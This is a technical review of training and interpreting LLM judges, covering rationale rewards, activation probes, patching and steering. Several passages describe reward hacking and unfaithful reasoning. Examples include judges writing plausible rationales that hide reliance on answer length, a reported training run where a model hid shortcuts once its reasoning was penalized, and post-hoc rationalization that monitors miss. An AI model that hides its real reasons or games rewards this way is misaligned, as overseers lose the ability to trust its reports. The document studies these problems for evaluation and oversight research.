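Wang, Wang and colleagues use the bonus rule. GPT-5-mini extracts the main arguments from the judge's critique and from a human-written one, leaving out minor complaints, and scores their overlap using F1. The judge gets the bonus if the overlap is above 0.5 and the verdict is correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues chose F1 over recall, which only counts how many of the human's arguments the judge covers, partly because rewarding recall tended to lead to reward hacking.

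Most preference data has no human critiques. Giving the bonus only on examples with critiques, and rewarding only the verdict on the rest, worked worse than rewarding only the verdict on every example. The researchers blame the conflicting signals. They instead trained another model on the examples with critiques to predict the bonus, then used its predictions for the rest. They had to keep updating this model because its predictions became less accurate as the judge's writing changed.

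The 7B judge trained with the bonus averaged 63.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for the same training without it. The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but that doesn't match the seven scores it lists. A judge that received the bonus even when its verdict was wrong averaged 62.8%, and its overlap with human critiques stopped improving or fell later in training.

Training with the better judge also produced a better model. Four AI judges compared answers from two models, one trained with this judge and one with a verdict-only judge. On average, they preferred the first model's answers 52.3% of the time and the second's 39.4%. The first model's answers were also shorter, so a bias toward longer answers can't explain the preference. In another test, the two training judges each picked the best of eight computer programs. The programs chosen by the judge trained with the bonus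 passed 86.0% of the time. Those chosen by the verdict-only judge passed 75.0% of the time, slightly below the 77.1% for a single program with no selection.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, replaced the single similarity score with a checklist. They trained a model on 12,000 human critiques to list the points that a good critique of each pair should make. A verifier then marks each point as correctly covered, missing or misstated. If *m* points are covered, *u* are missing and *e* are misstated, the bonus is proportional to

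2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

If the checklist has four points, a critique that covers two and omits the other two scores 4/6, or 0.67. If it misstates one of those two instead of omitting it, it scores 4/7, or 0.57, so misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it. But the formula counts only points on the checklist, so a judge can add an invented reason on another subject without lowering its score.

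The checklist also helps when all of a judge's attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict, which would normally teach it nothing. The judge sees the checklist and the gaps in one of its critiques, then tries again without being told which answer is better. If it gets the verdict right, the new attempt goes into the training data.

Compared with verdict-only training, EnGRICH raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 65.9% to 69.2% for a 4B judge and from 67.4% to 70.3% for a 12B judge. Of the 12B judge's correct verdicts, 17.1% came with unreliable critiques, compared with 25.8% when Li and colleagues removed only the bonus. GPT-5.5 labeled critiques as unreliable by comparing them with human ones.

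The gains depended on the checklists. When Li and colleagues stopped training the model that wrote them, the 12B judge's average fell to 66.7%, slightly below its average with verdict-only training. Rewarding a judge for its reasons can evidently make its verdicts worse if the grader is poor.

### Scoring the argument without a model answer

A judge may have a good reason that no reviewer thought of. Sun and colleagues therefore score each rationale directly, without comparing it with anyone else's. Their score has three parts:

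- Soundness is whether the rationale's claims are supported by the answers and follow from one another.
- Coverage is how many of the important differences the rationale addresses. Another model lists these differences without seeing the rationale or the verdict.
- Decision support is whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, so a high score on one can't make up for a score near zero on another.

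Decision support uses fixed weights, which for science and coding questions are 40% for correctness, 25% for following instructions, 20% for completeness and 15% for clarity. Any criterion the rationale doesn't settle counts fully against the verdict. Suppose a judge chooses A on the light question, and its rationale shows only that B got the conversion wrong. The verdict's support is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, which becomes (1 − 0.20)/2 = 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the rationale also shows that the answers tie on the other three criteria, support rises to 0.40 and the score to 0.70.

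The short rationale may be more faithful, because the conversion error alone may have decided the verdict. The longer one would still score higher, even if the judge considered the other criteria only after deciding.

Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments of each pair and trained the judge to prefer the best to the worst, instead of using the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. A correct verdict always ranked above a wrong one. When all eight verdicts were correct, the ranking depended only on the reasons. About 3,000 of their 8,000 training comparisons were of this kind.

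The trained judges recovered more of the reasons people give, even though their training used none of those reasons. The share of reasons whose conclusions didn't follow from the stated premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. These results make it less likely that the judges had merely learned to satisfy one particular grader.

The judges also became less sensitive to the order of the answers, although their training never showed them the same pair in both orders. When the answers swapped places, the share of HelpSteer3 verdicts that changed fell from 38.8% to 25.8% for a Llama judge and from 32.1% to 18.6% for a Qwen judge. These changes come from the whole training method. To isolate the effect of the reasons, Sun and colleagues added the comparisons between correct judgments to verdict-only training. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and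 from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. Some of this gain could come from the extra training examples.

When a judge's verdicts flip less often because of order, fewer of its rationales omit an order effect that decided the verdict. But the training does not reward the judge for reporting that effect when it remains.

### Plausible reasons or faithful ones

In all of these methods, the grader sees the rationale and the verdict but not how the judge reached the verdict, so it can only select for reasons it finds acceptable, whether or not they are the real ones. For instance, a judge that picks the longer egg answer because of its length earns full reward for citing the other answer's muddled steps, and less or none for admitting that it chose by length.

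Training on verdicts alone neither rewards nor penalizes a judge for citing length as a reason. Rewarding good reasons discourages it, and the judge can adapt either by no longer relying on length or by no longer mentioning it. Both earn the same reward on any pair where the longer answer is better. If the judge still relied on length but stopped mentioning it, its rationales would become more plausible and less faithful.

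*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning during training, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions.

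The model in this run was solving tasks rather than judging answers, and the penalty only discouraged some statements. Training a judge with rewards for its reasons also rewards it for finding real differences between the answers, which should improve its verdicts. But the run shows that training can remove an admission from the text without removing the behavior.

The main reply to the objection is that the verdicts also improved, so at least some of these judges seem to have changed how they decide. A judge that had only learned to write better excuses should not score higher on JudgeBench, choose more working programs or produce better models. The model that Wang, Wang and colleagues trained gave shorter answers, which is particularly good evidence because a judge that still rewarded length as much as before should have made them longer.

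The evidence that training judges on their reasons improves their verdicts is less consistent than the individual papers suggest. Li and colleagues reran two of the earlier methods on their own data and compared them with verdict-only training, which averaged 65.9% for the 4B judge and 67.4% for the 12B judge. The reward from Wang, Liu and colleagues averaged 65.9% and 66.6%, and the one from Wang, Wang and colleagues averaged 66.3% and 67.2%, so neither was clearly better than verdict-only training. The comparison is slightly unfair to the method from Wang, Liu and colleagues, which could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, while the other method and verdict-only training used all 60,000.

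Li and colleagues also used the judges to train other models. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as word limits, the model scored 84.8% before training. Training with the verdict-only judge or either of the two earlier methods lowered the score slightly, while training with EnGRICH raised it to 87.1%. This suggests that rewarding a judge's reasons can improve its decisions, but that the result depends on how well the reward is designed.

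Even a real improvement in judging doesn't make the rationales faithful, because a judge might learn to notice more errors and report them accurately but still give some weight to length without mentioning it.

Sun and colleagues tested whether rationales respond to changes in the answers by making small edits that changed an important point in one answer from each of 1,000 pairs. In the light question, this could mean correcting B's conversion. After training, the Llama judge updated its assessment of the edited point 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5%, and repeated a claim that was no longer true 11.1% of the time, down from 34.0%. For the Qwen judge, the rate of updated assessments rose from 87.2% to 93.4%, and the rate of repeated false claims fell from 30.5% to 7.3%.

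A judge that writes the same explanation for every pair would fail this test. But a judge that decides by length could pass it by describing each error accurately without mentioning length. Detecting this would require planting a cue, such as padding.

Sun and colleagues used their edits only for evaluation, but developers could also base a training reward on changes to cues. The judge would see each pair twice, the second time with the order swapped or one answer padded, and would lose reward if its verdict changed and its rationales didn't mention the cue. It could get full reward by ignoring the cue or by disclosing the cue's influence. The reward would also have to penalize rationales that cite a cue that had no effect, or the judge could avoid the penalty by mentioning order and length every time. And it would cover only the cues that developers thought to change, so a judge could still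 rely on others without mentioning them.

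## Reading preferences from a judge's activations

When a judge's weights are public, researchers can examine its *activations* as well as its rationales. A language model is a stack of layers, and its activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. The last layer's activations determine what the model writes next, but those of earlier layers may hold information that never appears in the verdict or the rationale.

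### Fitting a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. Suppose the property is which of two answers people prefer. Researchers run the judge on many pairs that people have labeled, record the activations *h* at the point where the verdict would come, and fit

probability that people prefer A = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Fitting sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* but leaves the judge unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on new pairs.

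*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu et al., 2025) uses a more elaborate version. The researchers ended each prompt once with a statement that Choice 1 was better and once with a statement that Choice 2 was better, and recorded the activations at the final token each time. Both versions contain the same question and answers, so subtracting one set of activations from the other cancels most of what they share. The researchers also subtracted the average activations for each ending, which removes the difference between the words "1" and "2".

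They fitted a classifier to these differences using human labels. They also made a probe without labels, using the direction along which the differences varied most, which they assumed separates better choices from worse ones. Both kinds of probe agreed with people on MT-bench more often than the same models' prompted verdicts did. Across six other datasets, the probes without labels beat prompting for every model but the smallest. The results from these probes are useful evidence because the probes can't have learned people's preferences from labels.

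### Why probes need controls

A probe may be accurate because it has learned the task itself and not because the activations encode the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. Their probes assigned each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The language model can't have encoded these tags, so a probe can do well only by memorizing them. They define

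selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A larger probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two are about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model.

Researchers who probe judges usually check the probe by shuffling the labels. They refit it with the preferred answers assigned at random, and it should then be right about half the time on new pairs. A higher score would suggest a flaw in the test, such as the same pairs appearing in both training and test data. But shuffling can't expose a probe that relies on answer length, because it also breaks the link between length and the labels.

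In the first version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), a small neural network reading a model's activations picked the reply people preferred 95.2% of the time, and a linear probe 84.5% of the time. But the test did not control for the order of the replies. It always put the preferred reply first, and the network had learned to favor the first reply. Fixing this and other problems lowered the figures to about 65% and 61%.

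### Decoding, influence and use

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studies 64 open-weight models and distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. Suppose the judge in the egg example picks the padded answer B, but a probe can predict from its activations that people prefer A. This shows that the information can be *decoded*. If researchers edit the activations and the verdict changes to A, the activations also *influence* the verdict. Neither result shows that the judge *used* the information when it picked B. A model may represent a fact about the answers without that fact affecting its verdict, and an edit may put the model into a state it never reaches on its own.

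Mukherjee and Sitaram provide evidence of decoding and influence but do not settle whether the judge uses the decoded information to reach its verdict. Faithfulness depends on use, because a faithful rationale gives the factors that determined the verdict. Even if a probe finds that the activations encode A's accuracy, a rationale that omits accuracy could still be faithful, because accuracy may not have affected the verdict.

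### Activations that agree with people more than verdicts do

Their most striking result comes from the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks like the better one. They took each judge's verdict from the probabilities it gave to the verdict tokens, averaged over both answer orders to cancel position bias. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, worse than guessing, while probes fitted to the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. On the benchmark's easier part, the median judge's own verdicts scored 89%.

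The comparison favors the probes because they were trained on human labels for this benchmark and the judges were not. The shorter answer is usually the better one there, and always choosing it would score 79.9%. A probe could therefore achieve most of the 84.6% score by detecting length.

To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before fitting the probes. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes fitted to shuffled labels. The probes still beat this control for all 50 judges, so their success doesn't come only from those nine features, although it may come partly from unmeasured surface features. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, the probes scored 68.4% and the verdicts 48.2%. This fairer comparison reduces the gap from 39 points to about 20.

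The judges also had no chance to reason before giving their verdicts. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that forcing an immediate verdict can misrepresent a judge. Three Qwen3 judges would not have started their response with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On such pairs, pooled from all the study's judges, the verdict read from the first token changed with the order of the answers 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judges wrote their full responses. Accuracy moved by less than a point in seven of ten conditions, so the method probably distorts measurements of position bias more than Mukherjee and Sitaram's accuracy figures. But a judge that could work through the LLMBar answers in writing might close some of the gap between its activations and its verdict.

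### When probing helps

The advantage of probes varies greatly between benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy for the 50 judges and the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the answers' lengths. Mukherjee and Sitaram call the classifier's accuracy the surface-confound score.

| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
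| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| MT-bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The better length predicts the human labels, the more a probe tends to gain over the judge's verdict (rank correlation 0.90). This pattern also held in a second run of the experiment. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using a probe when the score for how well length predicts the labels is above about 0.75, though they call this a rule of thumb from eight benchmarks.

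The researchers interpret the pattern as a sign that probes help when surface features mislead the verdict. Another explanation is that probes gain most where length gives them an easy rule to learn. On RewardBench 2, the length-only classifier beat the probe, and once the researchers had removed the surface features, a probe beat its shuffled control by only 8.6 points. Probes also transferred poorly. They beat the verdicts on only one of the eight benchmarks when that benchmark was left out of the training data, although a version trained on pooled datasets gained 3 points. Probes would transfer poorly if they had partly learned which surface features go with the better answer on each benchmark. Both explanations are probably partly right, since length can't easily explain the gain in the length-balanced result on LLMBar.

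Mukherjee and Sitaram predicted that probes would not help when a judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric, because there is no competing answer that could be longer or come first. They found no advantage on two sets of human-scored answers in Indian languages, with 80 scores in each. But the correlation with human scores was close to zero for both the judges' own scores (−0.006 on one set and 0.013 on the other) and the probes' (0.017 and −0.053). These judges may have been unable to assess the answers, in which case their activations held nothing useful to recover. The result therefore only weakly supports the explanation based on surface features.

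There is also evidence that activations can help with scoring single answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025, a different group from the one behind *R-Align*) combined the score probabilities implied by several layers of a judge, without any training. The combined scores correlated better with human scores than the judge's final output did. One possible reason is that a judge's last layer can turn a good assessment into a poorly calibrated number, a problem unrelated to length or position bias.

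### Predicting position flips

A probe can also predict a judge's own behavior, rather than people's preferences. *Will the Judge Flip?* tests whether a judge's activations in one answer order reveal that its verdict would change in the other. Four small judges each wrote brief reasoning, then a confidence score from 0 to 100, then a verdict. The researchers recorded the activations immediately before the verdict. They ran the reverse order only to find out which verdicts flipped, and gave the probe no input from that run.

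They measure success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen pair that flips gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen pair that doesn't. Suppose three flipping pairs score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and two stable pairs score 0.5 and 0.2. The flipping pair has the higher score in five of the six comparisons, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

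The table compares the probe with a classifier that uses the judge's choice, the judge's stated confidence, the difference between the verdict tokens' scores, and the difference in length between the answers.

| Judge | Outputs and lengths, JudgeBench | Probe, JudgeBench | Probe, MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
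| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

The probes were trained only on JudgeBench, so the last column shows that they also work on a different set of answers. The flips they predict are not due to chance, since on 100 pairs, rerunning the judges with the answers in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47, depending on the judge.

A probe might predict flips simply by detecting which answer the judge is about to choose. If a judge leans toward the second answer, its verdicts for that answer are the most likely to flip. The researchers therefore also compared flipping and stable pairs only where the judge had made the same choice. In this comparison, the probe's lead over the other classifier grew to between 0.108 and 0.126.

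These results show that the activations contain more information about an order effect than the judge's stated confidence and verdict do, but not that they contain more than its reasoning, because the comparison classifier isn't given the reasoning. If a judge writes that two answers are almost equally good, a reader could also guess that the verdict might change if the answers were swapped. The probe may be picking up the same assessment, in which case it could be detecting close comparisons rather than the influence of order itself.

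Other researchers have used probes to estimate whether a verdict is correct. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, which *Will the Judge Flip?* cites, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to estimate judges' uncertainty. A developer could use either kind of probe to decide which comparisons to run again or send to a person, without knowing whether the judge's stated reasons led to its verdict.

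### Predicting the verdict before the reasoning

Activations recorded just before the verdict come too late to test for post hoc justification, because the judge has already written its reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) points out that activations at this stage may contain information copied from the text. A more direct test would be to record activations after the judge has read both answers but before it writes anything, then use them to predict its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram list a figure of about 0.80 for judges committing to a verdict before their chain of thought, but don't explain how they measured it. The best-documented experiments of this kind use question answering.

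In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models on yes-or-no questions. They recorded the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. Their probe is the average of the activations that preceded a yes answer minus the average of those that preceded a no. A new question scores higher the more closely its activations point in this direction. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

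| Task | Accuracy without / with reasoning | AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% / 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behavior | 89.8% / 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sports statement is plausible | 77.8% / 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% / 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe predicted the answer almost perfectly on tasks where reasoning made little difference to accuracy, and least well on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Probes on the other four models did even worse on logical deduction, with AUROCs of 0.688 to 0.778. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Probes could decode the final answer long before a monitor reading the text could predict it, especially on easy recall questions. On hard science questions, the answer appeared to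 depend more on the reasoning.

If judges behave like these models, their verdicts should be easiest to predict in advance when one answer is obviously better or the choice is a matter of taste, and harder when the judge has to check a calculation.

But an answer can be predictable before the model has settled on it. In the light-travel example, a judge's activations might reflect B's conversion error as it reads the answers. A probe could use this to predict a verdict for A even if the judge would reach that verdict only by working through the error in writing. On the anachronism questions, Cox and colleagues' probes had AUROCs of at least 0.988 for every model. Yet when they replaced the reasoning with a version that argued for the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

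*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction by comparing what a probe can decode with the answer the model favors at each point in its reasoning. The favored answer changed considerably and usually became stably correct only near the end. The paper recommends comparing early probe results with the model's favored answer, and testing them with interventions, before treating them as evidence that the model has committed to an answer.

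How early a decision can be decoded also depends on the kind of decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could decode whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. In *Why2Speak*, where a model chooses between acting and abstaining, a probe did little better than a text-only classifier during the first three-quarters of the reasoning. The probe's AUROC was 0.64 to 0.68 over that stretch, compared with 0.631 for the classifier, and rose to 0.976 at the end. That decision apparently could not be decoded in advance, at least with this kind of probe. The text-only comparison is useful because the prompt alone may reveal a lot about the answer.

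The model closest to an AI judge is a safety guard, which classifies prompts and responses as harmful or harmless. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained a probe on a guard's activations at the verdict and applied it to activations from earlier in the reasoning. The average confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both at an early token and at the verdict. Resampling the reasoning several times and taking a majority vote changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. Na concludes that the guard decides before it writes its reasoning.

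That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Na's earliest measurement comes from a token inside the reasoning, not before it. A flat average could also hide large rises in confidence for some inputs and large falls for others. Stable verdicts could come from a decision made in advance or from reasoning that reliably reaches the same conclusion from the same input. A separate comparison fits Na's view better. Na trained the same base model with and without written reasoning, and the two versions performed almost equally well, with F1 scores of 81.35 and 81.42. The guard evidently didn't need to write out its reasoning to do the task well, though a guard trained to reason might still use what it writes.

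### Comparing activations with the written reasons

Most of this work can't show that a rationale is unfaithful because it doesn't compare what a probe decodes with the rationale the model writes. A mismatch between a judge's activations and its verdict doesn't show that its stated reasons differ from its real ones. Maiya and colleagues compare their probes with verdicts given without rationales, as do Mukherjee and Sitaram. The judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* write reasons, but the researchers don't check whether those reasons mention order or describe the comparison as close.

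In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) come closer to the needed comparison, though their models answer multiple-choice questions. They planted hints and used a keyword filter to keep only cases where the reasoning never mentioned the hint. They then tried to predict whether the hint would change the model's answer, using activations recorded before any reasoning. AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 across three small models.

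They also compared their probes with GPT-5 nano, which read the full reasoning and judged whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. Probes that used only activations from before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano. Probes that used activations from the end of the reasoning did better, which suggests that the activations held evidence of the hint's influence that GPT-5 nano couldn't find in the text, though a stronger model might have found more.

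Another probe predicted which option the hint had named. For Qwen3 8B on one set of questions, its accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell to near chance in the middle and rose to 95% at the end, even though the text never mentioned the hint. The model's choice doesn't fully explain the rise, because probes could often recover the hinted option even when the model had chosen a different one.

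The same design would suit judges. A researcher could plant an author label, keep the rationales that don't mention it, and test whether activations recorded before the rationale predict which verdicts will change. But models are probably more likely to follow a hint when they don't know the answer, and judges more likely to follow a label when two answers are close in quality, so a probe that detects this uncertainty could predict which verdicts will change without detecting any influence of the label.

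## Changing a judge's activations to find what drives the verdict

Researchers can edit a judge's activations while it runs and check whether the verdict changes. This is a more direct way to look for causes than using probes, which only read the activations.

### Patching, ablation and steering

*Patching* copies activations from one run of a judge into another. Suppose a judge prefers egg answer B when B has a padded second paragraph and prefers A when B lacks the padding. A researcher saves the activations from the run with the padding, then runs the judge without it and overwrites the activations at one layer with the saved ones, which the later layers then use. If the judge now picks B, the copied activations were enough to reproduce the padding's effect.

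*Ablation* removes something. A researcher can set the output of one component to zero, such as an attention head, which moves information between tokens. Another option is to remove one direction from the activations. If *h* is the list of activations at a token and *u* is a direction of length 1, then

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*.

With *h* = (3, 4) and *u* = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

*Steering* adds a direction *v*, multiplied by a strength α:

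*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

Steering the activations (3, 4) along *v* = (1, 0) gives (5, 4) when α = 2 and (1, 4) when α = −2. Steering adds the same amount to every input's value along the direction, whereas ablation replaces all those values with a single one.

### Where in the network the verdict forms

Mukherjee and Sitaram used all three methods on 41 of their judges. For patching, they ran each judge on the same two answers in both orders and copied the activations at the last token before the verdict from one run into the other. They tried this at ten depths and recorded the shallowest at which the patch changed the verdict for most pairs. The median depth was 58% of the way through the layers.

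They also tried to read the verdict at each layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to that layer's activations. The reading first matched the final verdict at a median depth of 91%. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, patching could change the verdict at an earlier layer than the lens could read it. The middle layers apparently hold the decisive information in a form that later layers can use but the lens can't decode. The depths are approximate because each judge saw only 8 to 12 pairs.

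These percentages measure depth in the network, not time. A model runs through all its layers for every token it writes, so a verdict that forms 58% of the way through the layers could come after a long written rationale. The patch copies everything that differs between the two runs at that token, including any effect of the order. The result shows where the information that determines the verdict has arrived, but not whether that information is about accuracy, length or position.

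### Pathways for position and length bias

Mukherjee and Sitaram traced particular biases by removing smaller parts of the computation. Switching off the few attention heads most involved in position bias reduced it by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others, so the effect was not specific to the benchmark used to select them. Roughly half of the bias remained, so other parts of the model must also contribute to it.

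The researchers found a direction in each judge's activations that tracks answer length. Removing it changed the length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, which suggests a slight overcorrection toward shorter answers. But agreement with human labels stayed the same, so reducing a judge's length bias doesn't necessarily make it better at picking good answers.

These results are better evidence about a judge's ordinary decisions than steering is, because ablation removes a component from a judge that already shows the bias. If the bias shrinks, that component was probably contributing to it. The main risk is that removing a component also disrupts its other functions, so the comparison with random heads matters.

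### Attribution and measured effects

Ablating components one at a time is slow, so researchers often estimate their importance with an attribution method, such as direct logit attribution. Each component adds its output to a running total, and the last step computes the scores of the possible verdicts from that total. Direct logit attribution measures how much of the winning verdict's lead comes directly from each component's output.

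Suppose an attention head in a middle layer marks the second answer, B, as the longer one. The head adds 0.1 directly to B's lead, and a later component uses the mark to add another 0.9. Attribution gives the head a score of 0.1 and the later component 0.9. But if a researcher switches off the head, the mark disappears too, so the later component adds nothing and B loses its whole lead of 1.0.

Mukherjee and Sitaram found that this happens often in judges. Attribution scores had a correlation of only 0.31 with the measured effects of removing components. Attribution peaked around layer 30, while the measured effects peaked around layer 18. When they split the biased effect into direct and indirect parts, 82% of it was indirect, passing through other components on the way to the verdict, so the attribution method misses most of the effect.

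They had earlier found a correlation of about 0.97 for reward models that output only a number, but a check with random heads showed that this was an artifact, and the corrected figure was 0.32. A chart of the components or words that "contributed" to a verdict can be just as unfaithful as a judge's written reasons, and it needs the same kind of test before a developer who distrusts those reasons uses it instead.

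### Seven surface cues

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the Xu who wrote *Cherry-pick Override*) is the most detailed study of steering in judges. Seven judges scored, on a scale from 1 to 10, answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. The researchers then added a favorable or unfavorable version of seven surface cues to each answer. The table describes the cues and gives the change in Llama 3.1 8B's average score, which was 5.84 without them.

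| Cue | Favorable version | Unfavorable version | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | "GPT-4:" before the answer | "GPT-2:" before the answer | +0.01 / −0.38 |
| Verbosity | A few extra phrases | Shortened wording | +0.16 / −0.60 |
| Bandwagon | Note that most reviewers rated it highly | Note that few did | −0.46 / −1.56 |
| Authority | A plausible citation | "Citation needed" markers | +0.02 / −0.79 |
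| Sentiment | Neutral, scholarly words | Emotional words | +0.17 / −0.07 |
| Refinement | Note that it was carefully revised | Note that nobody reviewed it | +0.77 / −0.57 |
| Diversity | Note naming a positively perceived group | Note calling the author an extremist | −0.19 / −0.94 |

The unfavorable cues lowered the scores from all seven judges, by an average of 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 for Qwen3 14B. Favorable cues had much less effect, and a note reporting praise from reviewers even lowered Llama's scores.

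People who compared the answers with and without the cues rated them about equal in quality, though the researchers did not run this check for prestige. Some of the notes could still be reasonable evidence for a judge that can't verify an answer. These judges may have been unable to do so, because the printed prompts have a slot for the answer but none for the question, although Xu and colleagues define the judge's input as containing both.

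### Finding a direction for each cue

Xu and colleagues studied the activations of three of the judges, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded them at the last token before the score, with and without each cue. To estimate a cue's direction in activation space, they used only cases where the cue had moved the score at least two points the expected way.

One group of estimates summarizes how the activations changed, for example by taking the average change or the direction along which the changes varied most. The other group uses the direction perpendicular to a boundary between ordinary activations and the most displaced ones. Estimates within a group agreed closely, with cosine similarities of at least 0.91. Estimates from different groups had similarities of 0.55–0.65, which is far above chance but not close agreement.

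Treating a cue's effect as a single direction is also a simplification. For the cues analyzed this way, it took five directions to capture 83–89% of the variation in how the activations moved, and the largest captured less than half.

Choosing cases by their outcome also distorts the estimated direction. If every example of an unfavorable cue is one where the score fell sharply, the direction will partly represent a low score, whatever its cause. Adding that direction would lower scores even if it contained nothing specific to the cue.

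### Steering scores down and back up

Xu and colleagues added each direction to the activations for clean answers to see whether the scores would change as they do when the cue is present. They used the largest strength α at which at least 93% of outputs were still valid scores and the ranking of answers was at least as close to the original as it was with the written cue.

They measured the effect with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points scores must move to turn one set into the other. If every score fell by two points, the distance would be 2. The table compares the written cue with steering along that cue's direction, other cues' directions, and random directions of the same size.

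| Unfavorable cue | Written cue | Own direction | Other cues' directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bandwagon | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Diversity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Refinement | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Across the six cues tested, the cue's own direction had about 6 to 11 times the effect of a random direction, so a large disturbance alone doesn't explain the size of the score changes. The paper's summary describes the random effects as an order of magnitude smaller, which is true only for the bandwagon cue.

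For a given cue, the directions for other cues had around 40% of the effect of that cue's own direction. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a shared region of bias with a specific direction for each cue. Each direction could also combine something specific to its cue with a general tendency to give low scores. A direction fitted to answers that really are bad would help distinguish these two interpretations.

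The comparison for authority may also be unfair, because the directions swapped in from other cues come from the method that looks for the greatest variation, while the 1.62 comes from a classifier. The first method's best result for authority was 0.84, barely above the 0.71 for the swapped directions.

The researchers then subtracted the directions from the activations for answers with unfavorable cues. This reversed 52–62% of the drop in scores for the three cues they tested, and 45–54% on examples they had not used to estimate the directions. Having a language model rewrite the answer to neutralize the cue reversed only 9–15%, though deleting an added note by hand would restore the original answer exactly.

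They regard success in both directions as their main causal evidence. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because subtracting any direction that lowers scores when added should raise them. They also steered only answers whose scores they knew the cue had lowered. Applying the same correction to every answer would probably inflate the scores of answers the cue had not affected.

### Predicting unfair scores

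The same directions can also help predict when a cue will lower a score by at least one point. Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on how far the activations at each layer extend along the directions, using six of the benchmarks. On the other three, it had an AUROC of 0.82. GPT-4o-mini, which read the answer and guessed whether a judge would mark it down, had an AUROC of about 0.63. A more flexible classifier did better on the six training benchmarks (0.90) but worse on the other three (0.75).

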